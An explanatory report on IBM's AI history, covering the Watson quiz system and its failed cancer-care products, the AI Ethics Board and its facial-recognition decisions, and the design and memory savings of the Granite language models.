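# IBM's AI leadership: from Watson to Granite and the AI Ethics Board

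## Who led Watson and what became of it, 2011 to 2022

IBM (International Business Machines) is an American technology company based in Armonk, New York. It sells software, computing hardware and consulting, mostly to large organizations. Its best-known hardware is the mainframe, a large central computer that banks and airlines use to run their transactions. Much of its newer software comes from its subsidiary Red Hat, which makes tools for running programs across a company's own machines and rented ones. IBM (2026) reported that software and infrastructure led its revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. In *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*, Kovar (2026) reported that chief executive Arvind Krishna tied part of that growth to customers moving AI from trials into daily use.

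Watson was first the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and later IBM's brand for most of its AI products. Since 2023 IBM has sold AI mainly under the name watsonx, a platform for building, running and governing models, and has developed its own family of language models, Granite. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it write. IBM releases Granite with open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run or modify the model. IBM's engineers assembled the 2011 Watson, which was not a language model in this sense, from search engines, databases and more than a hundred separate techniques for analyzing text.

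The chief executive decides how much of the company to commit to AI. The director of IBM Research reports to the chief executive and runs the scientists who build new systems. The heads of product units have to find customers for those systems. An ethics board, which Francesca Rossi and Christina Montgomery have chaired, reviews how IBM uses AI. IBM Research last changed directors in 2025, when Darío Gil left for the US Department of Energy and Jay Gambetta, until then head of quantum computing, replaced him, as Treon reported in *IBM Names Jay Gambetta as Director of IBM Research*.

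| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ginni Rometty | 2012 to 2020 |
| Chief executive | Arvind Krishna | since 2020 |
| Director of IBM Research | John Kelly | in post in 2011; by 2018 senior vice president over the division that included Watson |
| Director of IBM Research | Darío Gil | 2019 to 2025 |
| Director of IBM Research | Jay Gambetta | since October 2025 |
| Head of the Watson Group | Mike Rhodin | from 2014 |
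| General manager, Watson Health | Deborah DiSanzo | in post in 2017 |
| Head of the Watson business | Rob Thomas | until 2021 |

### How the quiz-show system worked

David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM Research, first pitched the Watson project to his managers in 2006, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). The New York Times article is based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists. The laboratory wanted a successor to Deep Blue, its computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

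On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and three contestants race to buzz in and name what it describes. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants need to judge well how sure they are. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analyzed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of those right. IBM's existing question-answering program, which four people had developed over six years, got 13 percent right on a sample of 500 clues.

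After months of failed attempts to improve that program, the team started again with a design called DeepQA, in which no single method had to be reliable as long as the system could learn how much to trust each one. Ferrucci's team illustrated the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

The system begins by parsing the clue. It looks for the focus, the words that the answer could replace to make a true statement (here, "He"), and for any word that indicates the type of answer. The word "maneuver" in a chess clue narrows the possible answers far more than "he" does. Hand-made lists of answers by type would have been of limited use, because the team found 2,500 distinct types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues.

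The system then searches a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, without access to the web during play. It extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, because it cannot recover a right answer missed at this stage. The team tuned the search until the right answer appeared among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. A preliminary filter that takes little computation then cuts the list to roughly 100.

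The system runs a new search for each surviving candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs grade the passages it finds. One passage for the pardon clue reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving rare words more weight. Another measures the longest matching stretches, such as the date. Both give Ford and Nixon almost the same score because the two names are in the same sentence. A third scorer compares grammatical structure and favors Nixon, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon. Other scorers check geography or dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check eliminated Thoreau, born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

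Finally, the system merges duplicate candidates ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe"), and a statistical model combines the scores into one number, the system's confidence that the leading candidate is right. The model has learned from past clues with known answers how to weight each scorer for each kind of question. The system buzzes only if its confidence clears a threshold, which it adjusts to the state of the game. If we ignore opponents and the running score, answering a clue worth *v* dollars with confidence *p* has an expected gain of *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or *v*(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above 50 percent. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer clues but gets a larger share of them right.

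Answering a clue took Watson two hours on a single processor, but three to five seconds on 2,500 processor cores. By 2010, when it attempted 70 percent of the clues, it got about 85 percent of those right.

The match took place at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on January 14, 2011, and aired a month later (Ferrucci, 2013). Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter, the other champion, with $21,600. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out that one or two games, with large bets depending on single clues, are too few to measure how well a system answers questions. Their earlier tests, on more than 2,000 clues that the system had never seen, were better evidence of its ability.

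### Rometty's bet on medicine

IBM's customers wanted their own Watson, but according to Lohr, IBM had little to sell. Ferrucci had warned business colleagues that his team had built the system for a trivia game and that it might fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. His colleagues listened politely. He left the company in 2012.

Rometty, who became chief executive that year, chose health care as Watson's main test. "Our moon shot will be the impact we have on health care," she said. The choice made some sense because health care is the largest American industry, it produces enormous quantities of text and data, and a doctor cannot read every new paper. In 2014 she gave Watson its own business unit, the Watson Group, under Mike Rhodin, an IBM software executive. IBM set up Watson Health as a separate business in 2015, with Deborah DiSanzo, a former head of Philips Healthcare, as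 general manager. David Kenny, who had joined IBM when it bought the digital business of The Weather Company, later ran Watson as a whole before leaving to head the research firm Nielsen.

Watson Health grew largely by acquisition. IBM spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and diagnostic images on hundreds of millions of patients. They included Merge Healthcare, which made imaging software, and Truven Health Analytics, which held insurance-claims data. By 2017 the unit employed 7,000 people. IBM was spending under pressure from revenue that had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. IBM replied that Watson was on an upward path and already an important part of its $20 billion analytics business.

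There was some reason to think that DeepQA would work on other tasks. When Ferrucci's team adapted it to a set of test questions long used in government-backed evaluations, a few weeks of work raised its accuracy from about 35 percent to more than 60 percent. But those were still factual questions whose answers appeared somewhere in a document, and treatment decisions differ from them at nearly every step. Patient records are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes, unlike the clean sentences of quiz clues. The quiz system learned how to weigh its evidence by training on thousands of clues with known answers, but oncology has no equivalent, because nobody can look up which of two treatments would have served a given patient better. The system could also skip the 30 percent of clues where it was least sure, but in medicine it would have skipped the hard cases, on which doctors most want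 a second opinion.

Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had recommended narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. At the University of North Carolina, oncologists who had watched the quiz show expected an answer machine, and IBM's engineers had not expected such messy genetic data. Norman Sharpless, who then led the cancer center, said the two sides talked past each other for about a year. They eventually found a task that suited the technology: reading thousands of papers for mentions of gene mutations and matching them to a patient's genetic profile. This sometimes turned up treatments that the physicians might have missed, but IBM never turned it into a successful product.

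### The MD Anderson project

Watson's most expensive public failure was at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 for the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that would read patients' records and the research literature, recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials. University auditors examined the project in late 2016 and found that it had cost $62.1 million, that no doctor had used the system in clinical care, and that nobody had tested it outside MD Anderson (McCallion, 2017, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*). The hospital had meanwhile moved to a new electronic records system that the software was not connected to, so the software's patient data were out of date.

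The auditors also faulted Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project until 2015, for signing contracts without authority and for approving payment for services that contractors had not delivered. Chin disputed most of this in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She called one signature "genuinely a mistake" but said that the contractors had met their obligations, though not exactly as contracts written 18 months earlier had specified. She also said that the hospital's technology chiefs had attended weekly meetings. She believed the auditors were judging a research experiment as if it were an office computer system.

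The audit is weaker evidence about Watson than its notoriety suggests. It reviewed procurement, and the auditors stated that readers should not take it as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed it had it chosen to. According to the trade magazine MM&M, IBM told Forbes that the tool's recommendations had agreed with experts 90 percent of the time. But the auditors also found that IBM itself had withdrawn support in September 2016, which fits poorly with the company's account.

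Chin said in the Scientific American article that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and that a shortage of patient data was a deeper obstacle. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few once researchers divide them into the subgroups that respond differently to a drug, and IBM had no network of hospitals to supply data on more. IBM answered that her project was separate from Watson for Oncology, the product it was selling to hospitals, and that it had since made progress in obtaining data.

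### Watson for Oncology and the question of agreement

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A user entered a patient's details, and the program marked treatments green if recommended, orange if worth considering and red if not recommended. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Doctors decided how the program sorted treatments by color. Reporters watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare it for bladder cancer, and the group soon reached patients whose tumors had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. No good trial settled what to do next, but the program had to assign a color, so the doctors chose one. Their preferences determined the recommendation, and the program displayed published studies beside it as supporting reading. Andrew Seidman,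 one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that where trials are lacking, the experience of specialists who see thousands of patients is the next best thing, and that smaller hospitals deserve access to it.

Nearly all the published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often the program agreed with doctors, rather than whether patients did better with it, which a hospital would still want to know. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared the program's output with the decisions of a tumor board, a panel of specialists who decide treatment jointly, at Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India. It covered 638 breast cancers and reported agreement in 93 percent.

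Enrico Coiera, a specialist in health informatics, examined that figure critically in *Journal Review* (Coiera, 2018). Agreement at the first comparison was 73 percent. The researchers then sent the cases of disagreement back to the board, because treatments had changed since its original decisions, and recalculated the rate. The board did this second review blind, which guards against deference to the program. But because only the disagreements went back, the second review could raise the rate or leave it unchanged, but not lower it, even though the board might also have changed its mind about some of the original agreements. The study also counted a case as agreement if the board's choice appeared anywhere on the program's list of treatments to consider. The board's choice matched the program's single recommended treatment in 46 percent of cases.

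| Measure of agreement in the Manipal study | Rate |
|---|---|
| Board's choice recommended or "for consideration", after second review of disagreements | 93% |
| Same measure, at first comparison | 73% |
| Board's choice is the program's recommended treatment, at first comparison | 46% |

Coiera also noticed in the study's appendix that two trained oncology fellows had read each case and entered its features by hand, so humans had done much of the difficult reading before the program started. Although people described the program as a machine that read text, he suspected it was, at its core, a fairly ordinary statistical classifier.

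Even a reliable 93 percent agreement rate would not show whether the program helped patients. The program and the panel could agree on an inferior treatment, and a case where the program found a better treatment than the panel would count as a failure. Perfect agreement would mean that the program had told the doctors nothing new, although it might still save them time or help a hospital without specialists. To measure the benefit to patients, researchers would have to find out how often the advice changes a doctor's decision and whether patients whose treatment changed live longer or suffer less. Because Sloan Kettering's doctors had supplied the program's preferences, the agreement rate in Bengaluru largely measures how similarly oncologists in India and New York practice.

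Results elsewhere fit that reading. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies of the program, in which agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended therapies were hard to obtain. An unpublished Danish study found about 33 percent agreement, and the hospital decided not to buy the program.

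IBM told the investigators in 2017 that it had presented data in peer-reviewed journals and at industry meetings, and that studies of the effect on patients were under way. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and former deputy health chief of Watson Health, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, saying that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes.

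In private, Norden had been far more critical. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides he had presented to Watson Health's management in June and July 2017. Although he had co-authored the Manipal study, one presentation described IBM's agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and added that a rigorous study at that point could be "embarrassing at best". That June, DiSanzo told a reporter that doctors would revolt if she took the product away.

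The slides included what IBM's specialists and customers had called "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Norden traced much of the trouble to the training cases. They were few, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and "synthetic", meaning that doctors and engineers had invented the patients. One or two doctors had set the recommendations for each cancer. Yet in 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, still said publicly that it had taken in data on all of Sloan Kettering's past patients and their results.

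Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding case came from testing and involved no real patient, and STAT found no mention in the documents of anyone being harmed. The hospital also defended the invented cases, saying that early training had used real records but that standards of care change so quickly that old records reflect outdated treatment. IBM pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. These replies answer the charge that the program was dangerous better than the charge that it was misdescribed. Invented cases may be a sensible way to train such a program, but hospitals were entitled to know that IBM had used them.

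### The retreat and the sale

IBM discontinued its genomics product at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology. By the time Lohr wrote in July 2021, Watson had become a collection of software tools for routine work such as customer service and accounting. For his article, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson with the language services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that it did as well on standard tasks and sometimes better. IBM claimed 40,000 Watson customers. Its share price was more than 10 percent lower than when Watson won the quiz show.

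In January 2022, under Krishna, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for an undisclosed price. The new owner renamed the business Merative.

Rob Thomas, who had run the Watson business, told Lohr that Watson had progressed over the decade from a technical achievement, through years of experimentation, to a business that sells products. Manoj Saxena, an earlier general manager, thought the original aim of pioneering work for the good of society was laudable but unrealistic. Ferrucci, who later founded the AI company Elemental Cognition, said the caution he had urged in 2011 "wasn't the marketing message."

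## The AI Ethics Board and its two chairs, 2019 to 2026

IBM's AI Ethics Board received its mandate in 2019, a year after two outside researchers showed that a Watson service for analyzing faces worked far better on some people than on others. The board's best-known case later concerned the same technology.

### The Gender Shades study

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a person in a photograph is a man or a woman. They were sold by IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese company. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft, whose product was among those tested.

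About 80 percent of the people in one standard set of test photographs and 86 percent in another had lighter skin, so a program could score well on either and still do badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table shows how often each program got the person's gender wrong in spring 2017.

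| Group | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 12.1% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

IBM's program did only modestly better on darker-skinned women than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time. These women were 21 percent of the people in the test but accounted for about 61 percent of the program's errors.

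Poor photographs could have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers therefore looked at only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people. Among these portraits, IBM's program misjudged 33.1 percent of the darker-skinned women and 1.6 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

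Buolamwini sent IBM the results in December 2017. IBM replied that it had spent nine months on a more accurate version with different training data and would release it within weeks, according to the excerpt she published on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. Ruchir Puri, Watson's chief architect, said in the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* that the new model used half a million images of a more balanced range of people. He said the model was not specifically a response to the paper.

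IBM reported that the new version misclassified 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women. A repeat of the audit in August 2018 found an error rate of 16.97 percent, about half the original rate but nearly five times IBM's figure. IBM had counted only the faces for which the program's confidence was at least 99 percent, while the auditors counted every face it detected. The quiz-show Watson had raised its accuracy in much the same way, by not answering when its confidence was low.

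IBM also blamed a shortage of varied photographs. Mojsilovic and Smith (2018) announced in *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset* that the company would release more than a million face images for others to train their systems on. IBM then built Diversity in Faces, a collection that drew on photographs from Flickr. The people who had uploaded them had no way to consent to this use.

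### Rossi, Montgomery and the founding of the board

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who had spent more than two decades in academia, joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to explore the subject, according to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021). The group published a paper that committed IBM to several steps, including an internal ethics board. *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021) quotes the board's intended job, which was to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI by IBM and its clients.

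Both articles summarize a case study of IBM that the World Economic Forum wrote with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Neither is an independent audit, because IBM takes part in many of the Forum's projects and Ganapini disclosed that she was working with a research team Rossi led. In a five-year review of the board, IBM (2024) also began with the ethics post it created in 2015 and did not mention *Gender Shades*.

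Much of Rossi's research concerns preferences and how a group can combine them into one decision. The World Economic Forum's *Francesca Rossi* credits her with more than 200 scientific articles and lists her as president of the AAAI, an international association of AI researchers. According to The Female Quotient's *Francesca Rossi*, she also works on value alignment, which is getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have, and on cognitive architectures, which are AI designs that borrow from theories of human thought. In one line of this work, the system chooses between quick answers based on past experience and slower, step-by-step reasoning.

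"Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it," she told Fortune (2021), meaning the people who build, regulate and use it. A review process that looks at uses of AI one by one follows from that view, as does IBM's position that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Christina Montgomery came to the board from IBM's legal department. She had been a managing attorney, a cybersecurity counsel and secretary to the company's board of directors, and she later joined the committee that advises the US president on AI, according to Aspen Ideas' *Christina Montgomery*. As chief privacy officer, and later chief privacy and trust officer, she ran the company's handling of personal data worldwide. She said in Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* that her task when she took the post was essentially to build "an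 operational infrastructure" and an ethics board around principles IBM had already adopted. Two of these were that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it, and that clients' data belong to the clients. IBM's *Francesca Rossi* credits Rossi with forming the board. Both accounts can be true if Rossi's group came up with the idea and Montgomery set up the procedures.

### From a proposal to a decision

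The board members IBM named in its 2024 review were all its own executives and scientists. They included the head of product management for its data and AI software, a policy specialist, the chief sustainability officer and Kush Varshney, a senior researcher. The board therefore knows IBM's products well, but some of its members are also responsible for selling them.

IBM employed more than 345,000 people in 2021, too many for one committee to watch over, so it gave each business unit "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who hear about concerns first. A project office under the chief privacy officer helps set the board's agendas and passes information between the groups. A network of volunteers promotes the company's principles among their colleagues. The Policy Advisory Committee, made up of some of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the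 company will accept.

Suppose a human resources team wants a program that suggests which employees to promote. The team's focal point would start an assessment, asking what data went into the program, who would use it and where, and whether someone could later misuse it. If the risk looked low, the focal point could handle the case without involving the board. A promotion tool probably wouldn't qualify as low risk, in which case the focal point would complete a formal risk assessment and escalate it.

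In *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, Reed described the guidelines for judging a case. Reviewers consider whether the use could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, and whether it complies with privacy law and industry rules. They compare it with cases the board has already reviewed and check it against IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy. A review usually produces a set of conditions, which IBM calls guardrails. For the promotion tool, one condition might be that a manager makes the final choice. Jon Lester, who ran HR technology at IBM and presented several proposals to the board before joining it, told IBM that the board's advice helped ensure that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans".

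The arrangement depends heavily on the focal points. They speed up approval of low-risk projects, which Reed counted as a benefit, but they belong to the unit whose project they screen and decide whether the board sees it. A mistake at this stage would be hard for the board to notice.

IBM has described few of the board's actual cases. In the Metacast podcast *How a human-centered approach is building trustworthy AI*, a board member recalled that IBM considered technology for vaccine passports and immunity certificates during the COVID-19 pandemic. The project came before the board several times. Members discussed what IBM was willing to do as well as what it could do, and the speaker thought that having limits in advance had helped staff move faster.

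It is less clear who can stop a product or a contract. Rossi said in Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) that the board "makes all the decisions about AI ethics", and Reed mentioned a list of uses that need its approval. These statements suggest that the board can block at least the uses on the list. But IBM does not explain in its accounts of the process whether the Policy Advisory Committee or the chief executive can overrule a refusal, or what happens when a business unit objects to one.

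### Facial recognition and the Home Office contract

On June 8, 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Krishna wrote to five Democratic members of Congress about police reform. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprinted the letter. He wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and that it opposed the use of any such technology, including other vendors', for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He did not define "general purpose". He also left open whether police should use face recognition, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" they should.

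Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's decision the boldest step yet by a large technology company against discriminatory uses. Within days, Amazon paused sales of its facial recognition software to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until there was a national law, but both kept their products. According to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, IBM gave up its general product but would continue to support existing customers.

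Krishna did not mention the ethics board in the letter. The account of its role comes from *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee. Montgomery said the board had been "central" to the decision and had considered both the risk of the technology and the public debate about it. As co-chair, she had firsthand knowledge of the board's work, but she also had an interest in presenting it well, because she was using the example to argue that companies should have such a board. IBM has not released minutes or a written opinion that would show what the board recommended or whether Krishna had already made up his mind.

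IBM continued to work on British police databases. In August 2020, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had contracted IBM to supply a platform for police to search several databases and look for matches using an existing biometric algorithm.

A larger contract followed on June 28, 2023. IBM would take over and expand the Home Office's system for matching fingerprints and faces, for an initial five years. The Home Office (2023) divided the work into five stages in its award notice:

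1. IBM takes over the existing platform and its first fingerprint searches from the previous supplier.
2. It adds further kinds of fingerprint search for police.
3. It moves immigration records to the platform and installs a face-matching algorithm, which the notice calls "an enabler" for police use.
4. It adds the passport collection and records from other immigration programs.
5. It provides facial matching for law enforcement.

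The notice listed the value as £65.7 million. The Home Office later corrected this to £54.7 million (about $69 million), according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear*.

In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation published with The Verge, Wilding pointed out that the platform would compare one photograph with a whole database, which is known as one-to-many matching. Unlocking a phone compares a face only with the phone owner's. In September 2020 IBM had called one-to-many matching the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Wilding that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it.

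Imtiaz Mufti, an IBM spokesman, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitments. He said IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and the platform was not used for mass surveillance. It helped police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and it could not take in video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023) quoted a separate statement in which IBM again called the work "consistent with our 2020 commitment".

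IBM's reply is defensible on the wording of the letter. A system for one government customer is arguably not a general-purpose product, and Krishna never promised to stay out of police work. The lack of video also limits the system, since it rules out scanning a street. The reply is harder to reconcile with what IBM wrote three months after the letter, when it singled out the kind of matching it later agreed to supply. "Suspects" is also a poor description of the people in the platform, because the fourth stage adds photographs of ordinary passport holders, though the notice does not give police the right to search them.

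Whether the board's members ever saw the contract matters more for judging the board. Montgomery had told the Senate a month earlier that law enforcement investigations were among the uses of AI that raised "particularly high levels of concern", so under IBM's procedure a focal point should have escalated the proposal. In the reply that Wilding quoted, Mufti did not say whether this had happened. If the board approved the contract, its reasoning would show which kinds of face recognition IBM considers acceptable. By then Krishna's letter was no longer on IBM's website. TechSpot concluded from archived copies that the company had removed it in early 2022.

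### The AI Risk Atlas, the new name and the missing numbers

The board has been more open about AI risks in general than about its own decisions. It published a paper on the risks of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper separates risks that are new with generative AI from older risks that generative AI makes worse and from those that all AI systems share. In 2024 IBM turned the paper into the AI Risk Atlas, a free online catalogue of more than 60 risks of generative AI and older kinds of machine learning, from the collection of training data to everyday use. Each entry describes the possible harm and gives practical examples.

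IBM also built the atlas into watsonx.governance, software it sells for tracking AI systems. A customer answers a questionnaire about a planned use, and the software identifies the risks that apply. The atlas can help a company notice a problem it had not thought of, but it does not record what has gone wrong at IBM or how the board dealt with it.

IBM still called the body the AI Ethics Board in November 2024. In a later version of an anniversary article, IBM said it was "now named the IBM Responsible Technology Board" but gave no date or reason for the change. The new name may simply fit the board's work better. IBM says the renamed board oversees "AI and other emerging technologies", but the 2024 review had already given it responsibility for technologies besides AI, so the new name alone does not indicate a change in its powers.

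Montgomery no longer appears to be a chair. IBM's *Christina Montgomery* describes both her privacy post and her leadership of the board in the past tense. The Org's *Christina Montgomery*, an outside profile, lists her as IBM's vice president of government and regulatory affairs, a title that IBM's page does not confirm. IBM's profile of Rossi lists her as co-chair with the chief privacy officer, who is not named, and IBM's short description of the renamed board names no chairs.

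In its 2024 review, IBM reported that it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023, toward a goal of 1,000. It did not report how many proposals the board had reviewed, refused or approved with conditions, though reviewing proposals is the board's main work. Without these numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the board often changes what IBM sells or approves nearly everything. Even with them, a low refusal rate would need interpreting, since it could also mean that teams had learned not to propose bad ideas. Publishing the numbers should not require much new record-keeping, because IBM (2023) said that the results of the board's reviews were available to all its employees.

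## Arvind Krishna, IBM Research and the Granite models, 2020 to 2026

Arvind Krishna, an engineer who had run IBM's cloud and software business, became chief executive in April 2020. He had championed IBM's largest acquisition, the $34 billion purchase of Red Hat in 2019. His first priority was hybrid cloud, the mix of owned and rented machines that Red Hat's tools support. In 2021 IBM spun off most of its business of running other companies' data centers as a new company, Kyndryl. Within months, IBM also sold Watson Health's data.

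AI became a main product for IBM again in May 2023, with watsonx. Under Rometty, IBM had sold Watson as an expert that could advise doctors, whereas it sold watsonx as a set of tools. Customers choose a model from IBM or another company, adapt it with their own data, and run it in their own data center or a rented one. IBM's own models for the platform were mostly small. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes of storage, and IBM Research's *The future of AI is in your hands* argued that a model that runs on a laptop or phone is often good enough. For example, an insurer that wants to extract invoice numbers from a million scanned pages has little use for a large model's other abilities, and may want to keep the pages on its own premises.

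Krishna still described AI as one of IBM's four platforms. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*, quoted him listing it third, after the mainframe and hybrid cloud and before quantum computing.

### The people behind Granite

Darío Gil directed IBM Research through the launch of watsonx and most of the Granite releases. In January 2025 President Trump nominated him as under secretary for science and innovation at the US Department of Energy, and he took office on September 26. Four days later, Krishna (2025) told employees in *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research* that Jay Gambetta was the new director. Krishna praised Gambetta for turning quantum computing from basic science into systems that clients were already using, and wrote that research succeeds when it also delivers value to IBM and its clients.

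Kate Soule, director of technical product management, runs Granite as a product. Rameswar Panda, an engineer at IBM Research, is the main architect of the language models. In 2025, Sriram Raghavan was IBM Research's vice president for AI, and David Cox was its vice president for AI models.

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First Granite models | September 2023 | Available through watsonx |
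| Granite Code | May 2024 | Open weights, 3 to 34 billion parameters |
| Granite 3.0 | October 2024 | First mixture-of-experts models |
| Granite 3.2 | February 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning that users can turn on or off |
| Granite 3.3 | April 2025 | Speech transcription and translation |
| Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | Hybrid design that needs less memory |
| Granite 4.1 | April 2026 | Return to a conventional design |
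| Granite 4.2 | August 2026 | Reasoning by default, training for multi-step tasks |
| Granite Vision 5.0 | December 2026 | New model for reading documents |

IBM releases the main models under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use.

### The 4.0 hybrid and the memory for a long document

Most language models are transformers, which generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each new token, a transformer's attention layers use information from every earlier token. To avoid recomputing that information, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. This store is called the attention cache, and it grows with every token of a document.

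Granite 4.0 replaced most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which process the text in order and keep updating a summary of fixed size. The summary takes no more memory after a thousand pages than after one, but it has to leave things out. Soule and Bergmann acknowledged in *IBM Granite 4.0* that attention still works better for some tasks, such as learning a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. They described a compromise of nine Mamba-2 layers to each attention layer.

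How much memory this saves depends on the dimensions of the model. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives them for a later 8-billion-parameter model in which every layer uses attention. It has 40 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values ("heads") of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes at the usual 16-bit precision. One token therefore takes

2 (key and value) × 40 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 163,840 bytes.

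A document of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a 300-page book, needs 21.5 gigabytes (GB) of cache. If the same model followed the nine-to-one design, only 4 of its 40 layers would keep a cache, and the document would need 2.1 GB, or 90 percent less. The computer also has to hold the model's parameters, which take up about 16 GB in either case, so the total saving depends on how many documents the model handles at once.

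| Book-length documents at once | All attention | Nine-to-one hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 18 GB | 52% |
| 2 | 59 GB | 20 GB | 66% |
| 3 | 80 GB | 22 GB | 72% |
| 8 | 188 GB | 33 GB | 82% |

These figures leave out the Mamba layers' summaries and the working memory that any model needs. IBM claimed a memory reduction of over 70 percent for long inputs and several simultaneous sessions. The calculation makes that believable, though the reduction would be almost nothing for someone asking one short question.

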